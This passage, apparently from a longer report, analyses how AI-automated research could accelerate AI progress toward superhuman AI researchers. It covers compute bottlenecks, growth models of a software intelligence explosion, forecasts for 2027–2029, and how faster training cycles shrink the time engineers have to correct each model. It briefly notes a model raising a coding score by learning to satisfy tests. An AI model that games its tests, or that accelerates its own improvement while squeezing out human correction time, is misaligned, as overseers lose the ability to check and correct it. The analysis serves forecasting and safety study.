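Research may not work like a Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on other work, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Even if AI makes coding instantaneous, the researcher can at most double their output, by spending all 40 hours on the other work.

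If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, a 2x labour uplift makes overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. This would shorten the 122-day interval to about 100 days.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 when the inputs work only in fixed proportions, 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function, and higher when replacement is easier still. Kwa used Anthropic's code figures to work out what the elasticity could be between coding and the rest of research.

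If coding and other research work had to stay in fixed proportions, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, because they would have no use for more. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before, which, taken at face value, rules out a strict bottleneck.

If the elasticity is one half, the eightfold rise implies that researchers now spend only about 17% of their time coding and write roughly 23 times as much code per hour. If it is 2, they spend about 83% of their time coding and write just under five times as much per hour. AI speeds up coding much more in the first case, but the extra code is less useful. The labour uplift is within 3% of 2.8x in both cases, which is why Kwa trusts that figure more than an estimate based on coding speed alone.

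One of Kwa's METR colleagues objected that the eightfold increase in code overstates the increase in useful work. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. That is not far above the limit of two, so a fairly strict bottleneck would still fit the evidence.

Kwa's lower estimate of about 2.5x allows for some of this. With Redwood Research's weights, it implies software progress about 1.65 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast in the second quarter of 2026. That is below METR's central estimate of 1.9x but within its range. Kwa counts only AI's help with coding.

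Tadepalli gives a general formula for the limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is below 1, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research output above (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people would produce alone. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is 2 when tasks must be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0) and about 6 with Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61. If AI can do 90% of them, the limits are 10 and about 370. The work left to people may therefore hold research back a lot today but much less after AI takes over a few more tasks.

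### Whether scarce chips cap the speed-up

Tadepalli's formula deliberately leaves out experiment compute, which is disputed separately. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the worry that progress requires experiments that use a lot of compute, so beyond some point, extra thinking may achieve nothing without more chips.

The best argument for a cap is that testing new training methods becomes more expensive as the best models grow with each generation. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers eventually have to test it near full size. Ten times as many ideas would then mean a longer queue for the same number of large tests. Companies already use a lot of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024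 went on final training runs.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which software progress depends only on experiment compute. Labour uplift then adds nothing, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI capabilities. OpenAI's record fits this model, since its compute and the length of task its models could complete both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025. But the paper also shows that adding human labour to the model leads to the same equation if labour and compute grow at similar rates. Both have grown quickly, so the historical trend cannot show which of them mattered.

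The best argument against a cap is that good researchers get more out of each chip by designing experiments carefully, dropping weak ideas early and predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If AI improves these skills, the effect is much the same as buying more chips. Claude Opus 5.5 already matches the best human attempts in TasteVal with less than half the experimental compute.

The idea that research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions is also hard to reconcile with recent history. A few years ago, AI companies had perhaps a hundredth of today's compute. If labour and compute were balanced then, companies must now have far more chips than their researchers can use, and extra labour should be extremely valuable. If the two are balanced now, extra researchers would have been nearly worthless then, yet companies were hiring them as fast as they could.

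Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher, one can probably replace the other. On this basis, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that replacement is easy.

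They then counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute. Because the best models grew quickly, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labor and experiments have to be used in fixed proportions.

Both results depend on a strong assumption and only 27 data points, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-full-size experiments never changed. This makes the second result especially fragile, although the idea behind it is reasonable.

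With equal weights and an elasticity of 2.58, a labour uplift of about 4.5x to 6x would double the pace of overall progress. If the elasticity were zero, no uplift would speed up progress. Even at one half, unlimited labour could only double the pace of software progress, which would make overall progress at most 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

METR's central estimate of 1.9x is above that limit, which is evidence against a tight cap, but only if Anthropic's experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli doubts that it did. In the equal-weight formula, each extra doubling of experiment compute halves the labour uplift needed for a given pace. Fast progress at a company that is also buying chips quickly is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if chips ran short. This matters for any proposal to limit research compute.

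Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This gives some support to those who doubt the cap, but much of the evidence remains secret.

### An experiment that would decide it

A company could settle much of this by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. The table shows how fast a team's software progress should be, relative to an ordinary team's, if labour and experiment compute have equal weights.

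| What the team receives | Fixed proportions | Cobb-Douglas | Elasticity of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| Ten times the labour | 1x | 3.2x | 4.6x |
| Ten times the labour and compute | 10x | 10x | 10x |

Doubling a team's labour would show whether proportions are fixed, but it would barely distinguish the other two cases. A tenfold increase would be much more informative, but few companies could hire that many researchers for a trial. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead, and avoiding this hiring is one of its advantages.

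The teams' best methods would also need a trial on a large model. Otherwise a team with abundant labour could collect small-scale improvements that disappear at full size, and the experiment would miss the problem that worries people who expect a cap. Redwood Research also considers multiplying the number of workers much less useful than multiplying their speed by the same factor. An experiment that only added staff would underestimate what faster researchers could do with the same chips.

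The easiest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could do this in an afternoon, but the answers would be guesses, with the same weaknesses as employees' estimates of their own speed.

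## Projecting how quickly progress could accelerate

A labour uplift measured today applies only to the present. If AI speeds up research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds research up further. But improvements also get harder to find, which slows progress. Many forecasters worry about a *software intelligence explosion*, meaning rapidly accelerating AI progress driven by software improvements alone, without more chips. Whether one happens depends largely on whether the speed-up from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

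### The feedback loop in one equation

Let A stand for the level of a company's AI software, so that doubling A gets twice as much research work from the same chips. Chan and colleagues use a standard growth model in which the speed of improvement depends on A and on the amount of research labour, E:

speed of improvement ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The parameter λ measures the returns to scale on research labour. If λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress. The parameter β measures how much harder past progress makes the next improvement.

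Now suppose AI does all the research. Labour then grows in proportion to A, because better software means more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips. Putting A in place of E and dividing by A gives the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves each month:

growth rate of software ∝ A^(λ − β)

Researchers usually state the condition for accelerating progress as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

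If λ = 1.2 and β = 1, then λ − β = 0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time that Chan and colleagues use, the second takes 3.9 months and the sixth takes 2.25 months. The table compares this case with three others.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time until the pace is tenfold |
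|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.15x | 91 months | never |
| 0 | 1x | 45 months | never |
| 0.2 | 0.87x | 26 months | 31 months |
| 0.39 | 0.76x | 18 months | 17 months |

The bottom row uses Chan and colleagues' own values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which they averaged from estimates for three areas of AI research. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of current progress takes about five weeks. If software supplied all the progress and each successor still improved on the last by the same amount, the invented correction interval would shrink from 122 days to 12.

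The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates much more gently.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Both Tadepalli and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, assume that λ cannot exceed 1. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio stays the same, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

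The equation leaves out shortages of chips and data, and it applies only once AI does all the research. Reaching that point would itself be a large step. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model would use roughly 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's daily work. If models had expert-level research skills and took no more computing power to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

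### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew. Nobody has measured it at a company where AI does all the research, because no such company exists.

Forethought published two papers on the question in 2025, and both start by assuming full automation. According to Tadepalli's list of published estimates, Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, while Davidson and Houlden use computer vision data to put it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21, and an estimate from computer chess is 0.83. Most of the ranges include 1, so the evidence favours acceleration but doesn't establish it.

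The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. They come from years when companies were also buying far more compute, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps much less in small training runs. So with a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical figures suggest. But most estimates also leave out progress in post-training, and counting it would raise r.

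The measure of labour is also crude. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field, so their answer depends on how they define the field. Economists have tested this kind of model on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so those tests are a weak guide to software that doubles every few months.

### Progress that comes in steps

Companies improve their models in steps, but the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made the AI researchers better. Ord calls the time one trip around the loop takes the *generation time*.

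When r exceeds 1, the equation's doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In the case with λ − β = 0.2, software would become infinitely good after 35 months. Nobody expects that, but the curve becomes very steep near that date. Ord proves that no such date can exist if the generation time has a minimum, however much each step adds, although growth can still be faster than exponential.

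Suppose improvements in the 0.2 case take effect only once every 4.5 months. The first step doubles the software level, and the fifth multiplies it by 2.9. After 22.5 months the level has risen 76-fold, compared with about 180-fold if improvements took effect continuously. Engineers at this company would have the same number of days to correct every model, but each successor would be a bigger step up from the model they had just learned to correct. Ord makes the related point that society at large would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

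How short the steps can get depends partly on how long training runs take and partly on how much a company can improve a model without a new run.

### Forecasts from 2023 to summer 2026

Putting dates on the feedback loop requires many more assumptions. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model with sixteen main inputs and about fifty lesser ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains how it works. Davidson used an estimate that training a human-level AI would take about 10^35 calculations, compared with 10^24 for the best models at the time. An AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, would probably need about one ten-thousandth as many calculations as the human-level one. To allow for bottlenecks, Davidson assumed that tasks can only partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67.

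The model's central result was that AI would take about three years to go from 20% of jobs to all of them, reaching that point around 2043. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow in 1 to 12 months. Changing the training requirement moved the date considerably, but some acceleration appeared under most settings.

The date soon became outdated. Investors took AI seriously earlier than Davidson's guess of around 2034, and both compute and algorithms improved faster than expected. With newer data, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

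Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a much faster scenario in *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

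The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. One milestone in this stage is *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

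Acceleration in this model depends on research taste, whereas in Forethought's papers it depends on efficiency. If AI's taste improves faster than good ideas run out, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. Otherwise, the acceleration can die out until the company gets more compute. Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from full coding automation to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years.

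With median settings, the new model predicted full coding automation in 2032, while the old one predicted 2027 or 2028. Most of this shift came from modelling automated research differently, and new evidence contributed less. The forecasters acknowledged that only some inputs came from data and the rest were intuitive guesses.

Their dates then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on the length of task that models can complete. Kokotajlo also lowered his guess, from three years to one, about how long a task (measured by the time it takes a person) AI must handle with 80% reliability before it can replace a company's programmers. He did so because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

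By August, Lifland and colleagues had a method that avoids this guess about task length. They take the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtract 1 so that no help counts as zero, and calculate how quickly the result doubles. They then extend the trend until the speed-up is large enough to signal full automation of coding, which gives nearly the same dates as before.

### The November 2026 update

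Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimate of a doubled pace, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x. If the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one without AI, then AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, which is also about 1.7.

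In the August forecasts, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. An acceleration that large is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A company can therefore be behind the scenario on benchmark scores but ahead of it on how much AI contributes to research.

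Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
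| Use a simple model by Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that progress continues at its recent speed, with no further acceleration. On that assumption, AI's taste would reach the level of the best human researchers in July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

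The projection based on labour uplift gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential trend may be too cautious, partly because it ignores the effect of further automation, but they also suspect that staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

The third method uses Anthropic's published records of how far it has automated its research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Five months is a short record from which to forecast progress on the last part of the work, which may be the hardest.

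The fourth method extends a trend in which each extra point on the capabilities index raises AI's usefulness in research by a larger factor than before. It gives December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, because the whole rise must then have happened in twelve months.

Davidson's simple model puts superintelligence about a year away, but it assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, so its result can't be evidence that they can.

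The last method runs the existing model with many combinations of inputs and keeps only the runs that reach a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026. The median date in these runs is February 2027. They tend to start with better research taste, typically matching a median human researcher's by September 2026, and they allow for further automation. When the forecasters also require the acceleration to have been only 1.2x in May, many of the fastest runs drop out, which makes the dates later.

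Under Kokotajlo's settings, this filtering keeps fewer than one run in 25. The surviving runs may have better inputs, which would help if wrong inputs made the model miss the acceleration, but they still share any fault in the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss and reached no firm conclusion.

The methods also overlap, since most use evidence from Anthropic and several depend on METR's judgement of how much of the speedup came from AI. If the pace doubled but AI caused only half of the increase, AI would have multiplied progress by 2/1.5, or 1.3x, which would be much less surprising. Most of the six dates fall in 2027, but this agreement is weaker support than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

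Every forecaster on the update expects SAR to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Forecasting TED-AI also requires guessing how research ability translates into ability at everything else, which the December 2025 model handled only very roughly.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people who ignored months of similar signs are now overreacting to one report. He would still be surprised if unrestricted development produced nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

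Recent forecasting results give some reason not to dismiss early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, a range of six to 18 months would have worked well. The groups that underestimated progress over that period may not be underestimating it now, especially since many people in them have just revised their views.

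### Research judgement that is hard to check

The fastest forecasts assume that AI improves at every part of research judgement at a similar rate. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes that assumption and gets a much later date.

The model divides research into three steps. Researchers first run small experiments. They then try the best idea at full scale, and *transfer* is the share of the small-scale gain that survives. Finally, the improvement has to be useful outside the tests, and *validity* is how well the test score predicts that usefulness. An AI can practise predicting transfer because the full-scale run soon shows the result. Predicting validity is harder to practise because a method might raise a coding score by teaching a model to satisfy the tests, and nobody finds out until people use the model on real projects.

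In the AI Futures Model, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. A standard deviation here measures how widely human researchers differ in skill, so 3 would take an average researcher to nearly the top. ronbodkin keeps that rate for transfer but uses 0.5 for validity, and TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. With 3 for both, it arrives in June 2027, 20 months earlier.

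There is good evidence that AI does better on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the length of software task that AI can complete 50% of the time. Compared with METR's usual tasks, that length is around 20 times longer for tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter for randomly chosen work inside AI companies. Together, these figures imply a 40- to 60-fold gap between easily checked tasks and ordinary ones.

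But this gap is in how good AI is now, while the projection depends on a gap in how fast AI improves. There is little evidence about the gap in speed. In Anthropic's collection of researchers' poor choices, AI's suggestions got better over five months, although another AI model judged them. The figures of 0.5 and 3 are both assumptions. If the true rate lies between them, the date probably falls between the dates they produce.

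Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts have greatly overestimated AI progress. The data measure the length of real internal tasks that each company's AI completes 80% of the time. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmark results are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and those in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long for both. The gap also widened between June and October.

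These ratios are far larger than Redwood Research's factor of two or three for internal tasks. Part of the difference may come from the stricter requirement of 80% success, and part from comparing real work with extrapolated rather than measured task lengths. Whichever estimate is closer to the truth, the criticism mainly affects methods that use task length to predict when coding will be fully automated. It applies less to the November update, which starts from how fast Anthropic's models are improving. However, that measurement has a related problem because it also covers only well-specified tasks.

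### Weak links

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that automation leads to an explosion. When a job needs many different tasks, the ones that improve most slowly end up taking most of its time and cost. This is called the Baumol effect, or the weak-link argument. One example is the bottleneck that arises when coding speeds up more than the rest of research.

Tadepalli works out when weak links would stop a software intelligence explosion. Earlier models assumed that AI had already automated all research, so they could not be used to answer this. They also assumed that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, and an explosion requires AI both to take over more of the remaining tasks quickly enough and to do more work per chip on the tasks it already performs.

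AI has to both become more efficient and take over more tasks, because neither can make up for a lack of the other. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks humans still do limit overall progress. If it only takes over more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips across more work. Each requirement has its own version of r, and the smaller one determines the outcome.

To estimate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking, Tadepalli combines the growth in the length of task AI can complete with data on how long METR's test tasks take people. The main result is that each doubling of this task length automates about 60% of the work people still do. The r for taking over tasks is 3.45, well above 1, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The r for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

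When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, 49% of the runs produced an explosion. That figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of runs is more reliable. It suggests that weak links matter less than people who argue from them tend to think, and that the amount of work each chip can do matters more. The model deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips could still prevent an explosion that the model allows.

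In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously but does not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In a later comment on Anthropic's automation records, Narayanan argues that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and speeding up progress are all different. In this view, AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people will keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to write down.

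This argument directly challenges measuring automation by task length. If the remaining human work consists of noticing that a project has the wrong goal, or that two teams' results conflict, AI could handle year-long tasks without reducing that work much. Narayanan points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear.

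METR's finding suggests that automation has already sped up progress at one company. This is evidence for the November forecasters' view, but a moderate speed-up is also compatible with Narayanan's, which allows AI to help a great deal before the human part becomes the limit. The two views differ more clearly on what happens as AI's share of the specified tasks nears 100%, where the forecasters expect rapid acceleration and Narayanan expects no sudden change.

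Narayanan also warns that speeding up individual researchers does not necessarily speed up science as a whole. Researchers have become more productive, yet by most measures scientific progress has slowed. AI could make this worse, because people who use similar models end up with similar ideas. Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI-led research.

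Much of the economists' case concerns the world outside AI companies. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who seem relaxed about early AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) expect it to take a long time to change the physical world.

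Even if AI changes the economy slowly, there may be very little time to correct models. A company can train a successor without waiting for factories, hospitals or governments to adopt the last model. Slow economic change would therefore give society longer to adapt without giving the company's engineers more time before the next training run.

### Measured and guessed inputs

The forecasts differ mainly because they use different values for a few inputs, and the inputs that affect the dates most tend to be supported by the least data.

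| Input | Source of the figure | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of progress | Measured, 1.1x to 2.9x depending on method | Starting point for the November forecasts |
| AI's share of the acceleration | METR's judgement, about 80% | Whether AI's effect is 1.7x or nearer 1.3x |
| r | Estimated from older research records | Whether acceleration can sustain itself |
| Growth in efficiency | Measured, but estimates differ about tenfold | 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result |
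| Improvement in hard-to-check judgement | Guessed, 0.5 or 3 standard deviations a year | 20 months in ronbodkin's date for TED-AI |
| Task length that signals full coding automation | Guessed, cut from three years to one | Kokotajlo's April date for coding automation |
| Step from research skill to general ability | Guessed | The delay between SAR and TED-AI |

Better data on efficiency would help most in judging whether an explosion is possible. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of Tadepalli's runs where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. AI companies know how much computing power their own models need to reach a given level of performance, and they could publish the trend without revealing how they achieved it.

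Judgement that is hard to check will take longer to measure, because someone has to wait to see which research proves valuable. Companies could start by asking each new model to rank a fixed set of proposals, then comparing its rankings with the results a year later. If the November forecasts are right, SAR may arrive before the first comparison is ready.

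## Working out the gap between model generations

Building a new generation of model has two parts, preparation and the training run. During preparation, researchers look for better methods while engineers write code and collect data. Faster research shortens this part. The length of the training run depends on how many chips the company has and how long it chooses to run them, so doubling the speed of research does not simply halve the gap between one model and the next.

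As an illustration, suppose a company spends 16 weeks preparing each model and 8 weeks training it. If research goes s times as fast, preparation takes 16/s weeks and training still takes 8:

gap between models = 8 + 16/s weeks

Multiplying the gap by s gives the progress made per generation, which is 8s + 16 weeks' worth at the old pace. This includes improvements that researchers find during a training run and save for the next model. All the figures in this table are invented.

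| Research speed | Preparation (weeks) | Training (weeks) | Gap (weeks) | Progress per generation (weeks at the old pace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 16 | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| 2x | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 5x | 3.2 | 8 | 11.2 | 56 |
| 10x | 1.6 | 8 | 9.6 | 96 |

At ten times the old speed, a new model arrives every nine and a half weeks and is four times as big a step as before. The fixed training time keeps the gap between models from ever falling below eight weeks, but it also makes each step larger, with no limit on how large the steps can get.

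The correction interval ends when the successor's training starts, and most of the remaining calendar time falls after that. If staff begin using model A on the day its training ends, the correction interval equals the preparation time. It halves when research speed doubles, and lasts 11 days when research is ten times as fast.

### When preparation and training overlap

The formula treats the two parts as sequential, but a company can prepare B while A is still training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same simplification and acknowledges that the steps would overlap in reality.

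If they overlap completely, and the company trains one model at a time, the gap is 8 weeks or 16/s weeks, whichever is longer. At the old speed, the gap is 16 weeks, 8 of which fall between A's first use and the start of B's training. At twice the speed, B is ready to train on the day A finishes, and if the company starts the run immediately, there is no correction interval.

A can't help prepare a model that was ready before A existed, so it would first contribute to B's post-training or to the generation after B. The company would therefore still have some time before A's mistakes affected another model, though it would have lost the chance to learn from A before training B.

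### How long training runs last

Companies rarely publish the length of their training runs. Forethought put a leading model's run at about three months in early 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate for the largest runs. Epoch AI found from 38 models that frontier training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

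Training runs should stop getting longer at some point, because a company that starts a run is committed to the methods and chips it has that day. If it has a fixed deadline, starting later gives it better technology but less computing time. When technology improves at a continuous rate of g a year, the best run length is 1/g years. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the longest sensible run is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027.

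Faster research lowers the limit. By the same formula, the limit would be 4.8 months if algorithms improved twice as fast, about nine weeks at five times the speed, and less than five weeks at ten times. At ten times the speed, the illustrative company's eight-week run would be a poor use of its chips, because it could get a better model by waiting for newer methods and training for a shorter time. Shortening the run to 4.6 weeks would reduce its gap from 9.6 weeks to 6.2.

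Companies may not choose run lengths this way, however. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a test of Epoch AI's earlier version of the model, found that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's proposed limits. But the data did not support the model's account of how researchers choose a run's length. The formula is more useful as a rough upper limit on run length than as a prediction.

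Some runs may already be well below that ceiling. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips working at 30% of its maximum speed would finish 10^26 calculations in about 39 days. Anthropic may have used more or fewer chips, so its runs may have taken more or less time, but a run of under six weeks is clearly feasible.

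### Making a run shorter

Doubling the number of chips halves the length of a training run if the work divides well between them, but getting more chips can be slow. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Overall, each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Some projects are faster, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which took about four months to build.

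In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would need more than ten months to double its computing power. If AI suddenly made research much faster, new chips would arrive too late to shorten the next few training runs.

Although these lead times limit a company's total stock of chips, it can use more of its existing chips for training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power for experiments in 2024. A company in that position could give a training run twice as many chips for half as long and have the same total computing power left for experiments over the year. Experiments would have to wait during the run, and engineers would have to make the larger cluster work reliably.

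The company can also use better algorithms to shorten the run. In September 2026 the AI company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open-weight Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the training calculations, as it describes in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). On the same chips, a saving that large would cut an eight-week run to little more than a day. Magic then used ten times as much computing and got a better model. Companies have usually had good commercial reasons to choose a better model over a shorter run, but one trying to get through many generations quickly might prefer the shorter run.

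### Retraining from scratch

The same choice is central to Forethought's analysis of whether the need to train every new model from scratch would prevent a software intelligence explosion. The analysis starts with an estimate that, once AI does all the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. This raises the number of doublings from five to six, so acceleration takes roughly 20% longer.

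Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very sharply. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would mean that two doublings were needed.

Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models in which AI has just automated all research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in these models.

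| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 100 days | First run lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the spreadsheets, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, far more than the 20% increase in the other calculation. The results differ because automation arrives more suddenly in the spreadsheets, so companies still have long training runs when research becomes very fast. In the other calculation, research speeds up gradually and companies shorten their runs along the way, so retraining adds less delay.

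Automation has so far been gradual, since AI already does much of the work at Anthropic. This makes the 20% figure more relevant than the threefold one, which suggests that long training runs would add little time. However, Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note, and it leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better post-training and more efficient ways of running a finished model, which would shorten the delay further.

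Ord expects something will eventually stop the cycle from getting shorter. If each cycle then improves AI by a fixed proportion, progress settles into steady exponential growth, much faster than people could achieve alone. The correction interval would also stop shrinking, but by then it might be very short.

### What release dates reveal

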